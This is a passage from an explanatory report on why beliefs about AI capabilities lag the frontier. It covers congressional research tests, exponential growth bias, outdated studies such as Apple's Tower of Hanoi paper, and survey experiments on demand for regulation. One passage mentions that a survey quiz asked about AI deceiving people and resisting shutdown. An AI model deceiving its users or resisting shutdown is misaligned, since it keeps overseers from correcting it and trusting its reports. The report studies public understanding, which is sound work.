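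CRS has already changed its plans because of the test. Donfried told the committee that the agency now wants AI to help with individual steps of the work, such as spotting which bills are about to reach the House floor. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* quotes her as saying she is "not confident in the accuracy of AI models" to produce analysis for Congress. She was also asking for $1.6 million a year for specialised models and five AI staff, and arguing that AI can't replace her analysts. A low pass rate for free chatbots helps both arguments, which is a reason to want a newer figure, though not to doubt this one.

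CRS and the Library of Congress plan to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, which may produce a newer figure. They wouldn't need another 3,000 summaries, because if a model passed on 30 bills out of 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 40%, far above the old figure. Mixing in summaries by human analysts, without telling the reviewers which were which, would finally provide a human baseline.

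### How officials catch up

Many congressional staff now learn about AI by using it. The Washington Post reports that the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025 and that about half are in use. But in 2024, the Congressional Research Service barred its staff from using ChatGPT or similar tools in their work for Congress without approval. The rule had sensible reasons, such as confidentiality, but it limited what the people advising Congress could learn about AI from their own work.

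Daily use can also mislead staff about what AI can do. The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise a party or a politician. A staffer who runs into this might conclude that AI can't write a political attack, when that ability has been switched off. Other staff see much more of what AI can do. One Republican aide gave Claude years of his text messages and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, which Claude keeps up to date.

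What staff learn about AI doesn't necessarily reach the member who votes. Representative Cleo Fields doesn't use AI, though his press secretary, Sydney Broome, told the Post that it saves her three or four hours a week.

Training is spreading, and nonprofits provide much of it. The POPVOX Foundation, largely a group of former congressional staffers according to Tews's *Can Congress Use AI*, teaches aides to use language models. Some of those aides treat the model like an intern who summarises reports, according to the Washington Examiner. Noveck's nonprofit, InnovateUS, trained more than 125,000 public servants in AI and related skills in a year, but that figure doesn't show whether they ended up with a more accurate idea of what AI can do.

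A staff working group in the House's own pilot concluded that it had shown a language model was useful in House offices, according to an October 2024 progress report (Committee on House Administration, 2024). That conclusion also leaves open whether staff learned what better tools can do, since they could find the model useful without learning this.

Fellowships place experts in government for months at a time. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. Technology companies and other private funders pay for some of these schemes, and Transformer notes that some people have criticised them for too often having industry links. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good on the whole, but asks why Congress doesn't just hire the experts itself.

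Think tanks and advocacy groups brief officials too. The Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. At the April roundtable, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, warned of lost competitiveness if Congress ignored national security. Such groups can tell officials about news within days, but they choose which news to share.

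A live demonstration lets officials see for themselves what an AI system does. It is most informative when the officials choose the task, because systems do some tasks well and others badly, and a presenter who chooses it can rehearse either a striking success or a silly failure.

It would be fairly simple to test whether training and briefings work. An organiser with more applicants than places could admit people by lottery, then ask all the applicants a few months later whether AI can do certain tasks, such as an hour-long programming job. More accurate answers from those admitted would show that the training or briefing worked, which a satisfaction survey at the end of the day can't do.

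Governments can also test AI systems themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute has examined some frontier models before their release, and Transformer reports that the institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for talent. Taxpayers fund it, so it has less reason than a company to describe the models favorably. Such testing can shorten the part of belief lag that comes from secrecy, but an institute can only test the models that companies let it see.

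Official reports can be independent and thorough, but they soon go out of date. Germany's parliamentary technology office had a study of generative AI ready six months after ChatGPT's launch. This was quick for a parliament, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 by then.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, can also become outdated between editions. The UK government set it up and has funded its secretariat, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. If an edition gave the frontier's time horizon correctly on the day it came out, and that horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the figure would be too low by a factor of about ten a year later (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), when the next edition was due. In October 2025 Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates between editions because the field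 was moving too fast for a yearly report.

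## Why do beliefs about AI fall behind?

An outdated yearly report can mislead the officials who read it, but most people never read one. They learn about AI from products they have tried, mistakes others have posted and news stories, and they may also want to believe certain things about it. Any of these could make an outdated belief persist. No study seems to have followed the same people long enough to show how much each contributes, so the evidence is mostly about whether a cause exists and much less about how large its effect is.

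### Free and old products

In April 2026 Karpathy argued that the gap in people's understanding of AI was growing for two reasons. The first was that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and had let it shape their view of AI too much. The second was that people who mostly asked AI for advice or help with writing would miss much of the recent progress, even if they paid $200 a month for the best models, because the largest gains had come in programming, mathematics and research. In the passage Willison quoted, Karpathy says these areas improved most partly because such work is easy to score automatically in training, and partly because companies concentrate on it, since business customers pay more for it.

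Karpathy thought that people who use the best coding agents for technical work could overestimate AI after watching a model finish days' worth of programming. They then argue about "AI" with people who underestimate it, though the two groups have used very different products. In the most extreme case, one side may know AI only through ChatGPT's voice mode, which runs on a two-year-old model.

Company data confirm that few people were using the strongest models available to them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed how many ChatGPT users had been using *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering (quoted in Willison, 2025). Before the release, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan used one on a given day. Afterwards, the shares were 7% and 24%. Plus subscribers could already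 pick a reasoning model from a menu before the release, so price hadn't stopped them. Fast Company (2025) used these numbers to explain why GPT-5 got a muted reception after weeks of hype.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares how much reasoning the model did for different users on the Plus plan. A user at the 95th percentile got seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. The average OpenAI employee got 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Among active ChatGPT Enterprise users, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used web search.

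The amount of reasoning people use is a rough measure, since easy questions don't need much of it, and 86% of Enterprise users had tried it. OpenAI also has an interest in telling people to use its product more. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison quotes, suspects that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that many people haven't found much use for a chatbot. Both accounts could be right, because a person with no use for a stronger model is unlikely to find out what it can do.

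Limited access can't fully explain why beliefs fall behind. Daily users barely outscored everyone else on the Rutgers quiz, although it tested general knowledge about AI more than knowledge of the frontier. Free products also improve, so the beliefs of people who kept using them should trail the frontier by roughly the age of the free model. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 is further behind than that, and a better free model in 2026 won't change their beliefs unless they try again. We still need to explain why a few bad answers were enough to make them stop.

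### Judging a model by one mistake

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people conclude about a model's other abilities when they see it answer one question. They call the rule people follow the *human generalization function* and write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, given how it answered a different question, x′.

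Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to get x right. They then saw a model's answer to x′ and could revise the estimate. The change in belief is

Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

The researchers collected 18,972 such examples using questions from 79 tasks. Fifty-seven tasks came from MMLU, and the other 22 came from a benchmark of problems chosen because language models did poorly on them.

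For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Knowing whether a model can answer a question about a television sitcom doesn't help them judge its arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose more of those pairs for the survey. When applied to 10,000 random pairs, it predicted that a person would revise their belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour would probably not affect what someone expected on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer might.

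AI abilities don't go together the way human abilities do. A person who can't answer an easy question usually can't answer a hard one, and people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six frontier models visual tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Anyone who judged Fable 5 by these tasks alone, as they might judge a person, would wrongly conclude that it couldn't write software.

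In lab experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people treated an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy, and its successes on tasks that humans find hard, as especially revealing about its overall ability. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer that was unlike what they had expected than after an equally unhelpful one that was closer to it. More experience may not change how people judge AI, since participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) kept expecting an AI's different abilities to be closely linked even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

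The same habit can make people too optimistic. Vafa and colleagues scored eight language models by how well people's expectations would match the models' real answers. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% sure it is right. But it scored worst for a user who has to be 99% sure, so that misplaced trust counts heavily, because its successes led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. The margin was small (0.379 against 0.392 for the top model), and the models date from 2023. Still, the result means that inference from single answers can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which answers they happen to see.

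A regular user wouldn't stay pessimistic for long just because people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). Suppose they see 100 answers from a model that is right 97% of the time. At those rates, they would revise their belief about 31 times after a right answer (97 × 0.32) and only once or twice after a wrong one (3 × 0.46). Each failure would have to move their belief much further than each success to cancel this out, and the percentages don't measure how far beliefs move. The asymmetry matters more for someone who sees only the failures, for instance because friends send them the funny ones.

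It is also unclear whether silly mistakes put people off AI more than other mistakes do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster, a pattern psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. Those algorithms were simple, though, and a newer experiment with generative AI had a less dramatic result. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

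The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids slightly more than errors on hard ones (to 23 cents rather than 25), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These participants had money at stake and saw a summary of the tool's whole record, which people rarely have when they see a screenshot of an AI's mistake.

The bids also fell by only six cents between one error and five. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration, the value of a try would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. The comparison is loose, because participants wrote their own prompts and may have expected different odds. Still, people seem to have underreacted to a clear record, which would slow the correction of any belief about AI, whether too optimistic or too pessimistic.

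### Steady doubling

Someone who had an accurate picture of AI a year ago still has to guess how much it has improved since. They may guess too low because of *exponential growth bias*, the well-known tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant proportion.

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria reported experiments in which people extrapolated such growth by intuition. If a quantity starts at λ and grows at rate γ, it reaches λ(1 + γ)^t after t periods. People's guesses were close to

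αλ(1 + γ)^(βt),

where an unbiased person would have α and β both equal to 1. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a follow-up study, α was about 1 but β was typically below 0.2. Take something that doubles every period. With β at 0.2, a person expects it to grow by only about 15% each time (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). After five periods it is 32 times as large, and they expect it to have doubled once. As the follow-up's title indicates, showing people more of the series did not help.

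Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, ran a modern version with 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, in March 2020, when the news was full of exponential growth. One group read that a disease had infected 974 people and was spreading by 26% a day, and had to estimate without a calculator how many people it would have infected after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. Adding the first day's 253 new cases every day would give about 8,600, so the typical student knew the growth was faster than a straight line but greatly underestimated how much faster.

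A second group read the same growth described as cases doubling every three days, and their median guess was 256,000. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, 90% of the first group and 67% of the second guessed too low. Knowing about the problem evidently didn't help the students much, since 83% of the first group and 91% of the second thought that most other participants would guess too low.

This is a reason to describe AI progress in doubling times. METR's figure of one doubling every 3.6 months is the same as growth of about 21% a month, but the experiment suggests that people given the monthly rate would expect AI to be much less advanced in two years than people given the doubling time would.

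As a simplified example, suppose the longest task AI can complete starts at one hour and doubles every four months, which is close to the average pace since March 2025. Someone sees it grow from one hour to two and expects it to grow by another hour every four months.

| Months | Actual length (hours) | Straight-line guess (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
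| 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 6 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |

People can update their beliefs about AI regularly and still fall further behind, because AI can improve faster than they raise their estimates. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every four months. Someone who starts with the right figure and adds one hour every four months would guess seven hours after two years. The actual figure would be 64 hours, about nine times higher. AI would have passed seven hours after about 11 months (4 × log₂ 7), so their estimate would be about 13 months out of date.

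The bias also affects how people see past growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. If people underestimate past progress in AI in the same way, they will overrate the models of a few years ago and underrate today's.

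It is unknown whether exponential growth bias shapes public beliefs about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the bias makes warnings about AI feel unrealistic, but they tested which messages move people, not the bias itself. The public revised its answers only slightly when LEAP repeated a question, which is consistent with the bias but also with many other explanations. The bias is an error in extrapolating from a starting figure, so it can't affect people who don't have one, and most people have never seen a chart of time horizons. It also doesn't explain why the US public in 2018 expected powerful AI decades sooner than researchers did.

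Expecting AI progress to slow can be a reasonable judgement rather than an arithmetic mistake. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February and concluded that growth had already passed the inflection point, after which it tapers off. METR's November results don't look like tapering. But the paper's broader warning that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile still holds, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

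### Research about yesterday's models

Someone who relies on published research instead of hunches and short videos would still mostly find studies of older models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested models that scored 10.45 points lower on Epoch's capabilities index than the best model available when the tests were run. That gap is about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, and any delay in publishing adds to it.

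The nine-month figure may be too high, because most papers don't give the date of their tests and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that do give a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. The wording of the papers may do more harm than the gap. In 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions are about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study of a small, cheap model with its reasoning and web search switched off. Its result becomes "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" in the abstract and "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" in a newspaper. The reader ends up with a false belief even though everyone involved has behaved fairly reasonably.

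Publication adds more delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications and found that, in 2026, 97% of those whose model had an identifiable successor came out after that successor. It also cites an analysis of 5,343 medical papers in which the newest model was typically 14.2 months old at publication. Slow peer review is only part of the problem, because 80.6% of the journal articles published after a newer model came out were already behind when the journal received them.

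### What became of one famous study

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that AI cannot reason. The study tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be increased step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023.

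The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did well on small puzzles but failed every time past a certain size, which the researchers called "complete accuracy collapse". Near that size, the models also began to reason less, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the puzzle didn't help. The models were recent, but stronger ones such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 were already available when the paper appeared.

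Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. He argued that if Claude and o3 couldn't solve it, their chances of leading to human-level general intelligence seemed "truly remote", though he acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

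Objections came within weeks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported a preliminary test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models had to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded. Their success is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because such programs are common in textbooks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, which is a clearer fault in the study.

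The Hanoi result held up, but its interpretation changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the test with the disks relabelled, so that models couldn't recite a memorised answer, and found the same collapse in accuracy. The pattern fitted an accumulation of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning. In a simplified calculation, a model that gets every move right 99.9% of the time, from the first to the last, completes eight disks about 77% of the time (0.999^255), ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time.

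Newer models also got further. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which used nine kinds of puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between the first and third levels of difficulty on the harder kinds, while GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth on most. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini models succeeded at stacking blocks, a task related to another of Apple's puzzles. Models still collapse on some problems, though. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on a different problem that required very long chains of steps. On the longest chains, they got at most 1% right without tools and 88% when they could write and run code.

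So the Apple study is still a good description of what certain models did in early 2025, and models working without tools still fail if the chain of steps is long enough. But the belief many readers took from it, that AI can't solve problems needing long reasoning, is out of date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends treating old studies as valid measurements of a particular time and updating only the claims about what AI can do now. Few people who remember a headline can do that, because the headline didn't name the models. Teaching materials can preserve an old limit in the same way.

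Corrections spread less well than the original finding. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down used data from February to June 2025. On 5 January 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) still presented it to Fortune's readers as a recent study. In February, METR announced that AI was probably helping developers more than before, though it had no reliable figure for how much. An April blog post, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), wrongly said that the update had confirmed the slowdown. Another, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), warned against posts making the opposite mistake, that METR had now found an 18% gain. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* said that the original had been "all over the place" and that its writer had only just come across the update, months late.

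These examples show that old findings can stay in circulation, but they do not show how many people believe them. The supply of information also does not explain why two people who read the same news come away with different beliefs.

### Pride, distrust and reasonable doubt

People may hold on to a belief about AI because they want it to be true. A translator who spent twenty years learning the craft has reason to hope that machines can't do it, and may look much harder for flaws in evidence that they can than in evidence that they can't. In his remark about the Apple paper, Willison describes a similar tendency among people who dislike AI hype.

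The evidence that professional pride leads people to underrate AI is weak, however, and METR's study is good evidence against it. The experienced programmers in the study thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. If pride governed such judgements, they should have underrated AI instead. But they had agreed to take part in a study of AI tools, so they may have been keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

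Distrust of AI companies is easier to justify. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that it behaves as people intend. An executive would probably write something like this about any new flagship model. Suppose the chance of her writing it is 95% if it's true and 80% if it's false. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the claim should then become only about 54% confident (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)), so ignoring it would be at most a small mistake.

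Company leaders' forecasts justify some of this distrust. Musk's deadline for AI to surpass any single human passed without that happening. Altman has written of a "Moore's Law for everything", a reference to the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises him and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman for treating exponential progress as certain. Outside experts were also too optimistic in early 2025. Before METR's developer study, economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, according to the abstract quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

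But a sceptic can't assume that every forecast is too high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted AI models' scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Progress was much faster than they expected, and they underestimated it again in a follow-up for 2023.

Reasonable distrust can also produce belief lag by itself. If a company's claim isn't evidence either way, we should keep our earlier belief, which we may have last checked in 2024. Someone who hears about AI mainly from the companies that sell it could dismiss each announcement for good reasons and end up two years behind. They would need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the seller, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because a computer can check every step of it. Distrust of the company is no reason to doubt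 that result, so anyone who still doubts it has some other objection.

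## Do people who know what AI can do want stricter oversight?

Outdated beliefs about AI can weaken democratic scrutiny only if they change what people ask for. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey helps test this because it quizzed 2,000 Americans on AI's abilities and asked them many questions about how to control it. High scorers were much warier of AI than low scorers.

| Share who agreed, by quiz score | High | Moderate | Low |
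|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Advanced AI is very likely to do serious harm if developed without safeguards | 67% | 52% | 30% |
| Superhuman AI should come only after proof that it is safe and controllable, or never | 72% | 64% | 49% |

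Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, defined superhuman AI as far exceeding the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. It asked about six risks of superhuman AI and six risks of a less advanced "expert-level" AI. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to see each of the 12 risks as a good reason not to develop the technology. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop it, high scorers most often chose international scientific organisations, while low scorers most often chose the technology companies.

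People who use AI a lot or work on it answered more like the low scorers. Among low scorers, 39% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily users, 46% of people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert, and 52% of people who work in AI. The Rutgers quiz showed that using AI every day is a poor sign of knowing much about it. People who build AI presumably know what it can do, but their income depends on it.

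Even the AI workers supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach. More than half must therefore have supported it too, and at least a few must have supported both approaches, so some of these answers evidently don't reflect a settled view.

### Other differences between high and low scorers

Low scorers gave less weight to both AI's benefits and its risks, which would be surprising if they simply trusted the industry. Averaged over the survey's 13 benefits, 67% of high scorers and 57% of low scorers saw a good reason to develop AI. For the 12 risks, the averages were 72% and 51%. People who answer a survey carelessly or have no opinion tend to seem lukewarm about everything. If that explains the 10-point gap on benefits, and it lowered low scorers' answers about risks by the same amount, it also explains about half of the 21-point gap on risks.

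Careless reading might explain more than half of the gap between high and low scorers on the questions about risks, because those questions were confusing. They asked whether mass unemployment, for instance, was a good or bad reason *not* to develop AI. A hurried reader could choose "bad" because mass unemployment is bad, and be counted as unworried. Between 20% and 25% of respondents gave a "bad reason" answer for each risk. But the question about the likelihood of serious harm avoided this problem by using a scale from 0 to 100, and high and low scorers still differed by 37 points, so careless reading probably isn't the whole explanation.

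The quiz's questions about deception and resisting shutdown are a bigger problem, because knowing that AI can do both raises a person's score by two points and also gives them more reason to worry. The correlation may therefore come from knowing about AI's dangers, and someone who learned that AI can finish a day's programming might not change their mind about regulation. Scoring the dangerous abilities separately from the others would help settle this. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Among high scorers, 59% said they often thought about AI's long-term impact.

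The survey described expert-level and superhuman AI before asking about them, so even people who thought current chatbots were useless knew what kind of system to imagine. Outdated beliefs about today's AI could still affect their answers by making such systems seem unlikely. Only 59% of low scorers thought anyone would develop expert-level AI, compared with 86% of high scorers, and people have less reason to demand rules for something they don't expect to exist.

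Low scorers don't consistently want weaker rules. The approach they supported second most, after heavily regulated development, was an immediate pause until safety is proven, which would be stricter than the drug-style regulation that high scorers put first. One published figure that makes high scorers look strict is also doubtful. Bryson Gillette reports that 71% of them opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, but the shares it gives for that group add up to 109%. Working backwards from the results for all adults gives about 62%, so the 71% may be a misprint for 61%.

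### Knowledge and regulation in seven countries

High scorers were also older and better educated than low scorers, and either difference could explain some of their support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compare people of similar age and education, using a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US.

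Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. People who knew more about AI scored only 0.26 points higher than others with the same age group, education, income and several other characteristics. People aged 65 or over scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35, and people with high education scored 0.66 points higher than those with low education.

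The 0.26 could understate the effect of knowledge, because Lundgren and Tallberg also held constant how risky people thought AI was. If learning about AI makes people want regulation by making them more worried, this adjustment removes part of the effect. The 0.26 could also overstate the effect, since people who follow the news closely may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record.

The knowledge test had only three questions, none of them about what the best systems can do. Respondents had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. Those who got all three right were more likely than others to want governments rather than technology firms to write the rules, but about as likely to put safety ahead of innovation. So people who know more about AI in general seem to want slightly more regulation, but these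 results don't show whether an accurate idea of its capabilities has the same effect.

### What an experiment has to separate

Experiments can get closer to an answer, because researchers decide at random who learns what. In a simplified form, the effect they measure is

change in demand = a × b + c.

Here a is how much the experiment changes people's beliefs about what AI can do, and b is how much their demand for oversight changes for each unit of change in belief. c is the effect on that demand of anything else the experiment does, such as frightening or reassuring people. The effect of outdated beliefs on oversight depends on b. An experiment may find no effect because b is zero, or because a is zero, for instance if people didn't believe what they read. It may also find a large effect that comes entirely from c.

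### Trying AI and having it as a boss

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) tested the effect of using AI. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three writing and reading tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

Using ChatGPT made people like AI more. Those who used it were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them or that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. They were no more worried about their own jobs, but they were more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected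 to gain from AI but thought others might lose.

This result fits the Future of Life Institute's finding that daily users are relatively open to unrestricted development, and suggests that using AI may be part of the reason. It is weaker evidence about b, because the experiment didn't measure what participants thought AI could do. All of them already had a ChatGPT account, though 23% said they never used it, so many may have learned little. They also saw AI succeed at harmless office work, which could make it seem both more capable and safer. The experiment used the ChatGPT of mid-2023, and watching a current agent work alone for hours might worry people more.

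Another experiment tested how people respond when AI makes a decision about them. In February 2023 researchers hired American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. They told each worker that either an algorithm or a staff member had chosen them for a task paying $3 or $1. Unknown to the workers, the task was the same in every case. Several days later, 1,502 of them answered an apparently unrelated survey about whether governments should use algorithms to make decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps.

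Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' answers, even among those it had supposedly turned down for the better-paid task. Yet they had noticed the algorithm, since they were less satisfied with its decisions than with a human's and put less effort into the work. People don't necessarily draw political conclusions from their own dealings with AI, so wider use may not produce better-informed scrutiny.

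What the workers read did change their views. The researchers randomly assigned them to rate expert comments that were mostly about AI's benefits, mostly about its harms, or about fashion. Compared with the fashion group, the benefits group was 12 points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and the harms group was 8 points less likely. Workers who were initially sceptical of AI also became more favourable after reading about its benefits. Views on parole hardly changed.

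These effects lasted at least four to seven days. But the comments mixed claims about what AI can do, such as judging more consistently than tired humans, with claims about whether its effects are fair. The experiment's questions were also about governments using AI, which someone can support while wanting strict control of the companies that make AI.

### Telling people that powerful AI is close

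Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried to change people's beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults either to a control group or to read that job-replacing "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more worried about unemployment caused by technology. None of the dates had a clear effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for job retraining.

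UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that participants barely changed their own estimates of when AI would take jobs. In the equation, a was close to zero, so the experiment provides little evidence about b. The 2026 forecast should have had the largest effect if people's demands depended on how soon they expected powerful AI, but only the 2060 forecast clearly increased worry about losing work. The researchers suggest that people may have found the 2060 forecast more believable. The experiment took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away.

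The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects. With about 610 people in each of the four groups, and a policy that half of them support, it would miss a true difference of six percentage points between two groups nearly half the time, even though a difference of that size would matter in politics.

Earlier research by Zhang avoids the first problem. Haslberger and colleagues cite studies she published in 2022, in which information about automation did change people's beliefs about its risks but not their policy preferences. They also cite an experiment by Aina Gallego and colleagues in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating the people who lose out. Neither Zhang's studies nor Gallego's experiment tested beliefs about what the latest AI systems can do.

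An experiment by Massimo Anelli and colleagues came closer by showing workers videos of language models performing the core task most common in their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). An accountant who watches AI do accounting sees evidence of a specific capability, which is harder to dismiss than a forecast. But watching a machine do your job can also be upsetting, so the result may come partly from distress rather than from what workers learned about AI.

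Gallego's and Anelli's results suggest that evidence about technology affects people's views on controlling it more than their views on welfare. If so, many of these experiments asked about the wrong policies, since someone could come to want much more scrutiny of AI companies without changing their mind about a basic income.

### Making people hopeful or afraid

Battiston and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would create jobs and raise productivity, some read one that they would destroy jobs and make work worse, some read a balanced version, and the rest read no statement.

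The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4 points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The statements predicted what AI would do to the economy without demonstrating that it could do any particular task, so the results mostly show how political messages affect demand for intervention (c). The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, and the other two made them about three points less willing.

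About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in policy views. This is fairly good evidence that the original effects had faded, though the smaller sample could have missed an effect half as large as the original. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had happened in the meantime and may have overshadowed a politician's statement about robots. Earlier research cited in the study suggests that new information has longer-lasting effects than such messages. Correcting people's beliefs about AI might therefore have a more lasting effect than alarming them about it, but the study didn't test this.

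Alarming stories also don't seem to make people care less about everyday problems with AI. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes experiments in which more than 10,000 participants read different accounts of AI's risks. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but participants remained more worried about present problems such as bias and disinformation. These findings are about worry, which rose in Menon and Zhang's experiment without any change in policy views.

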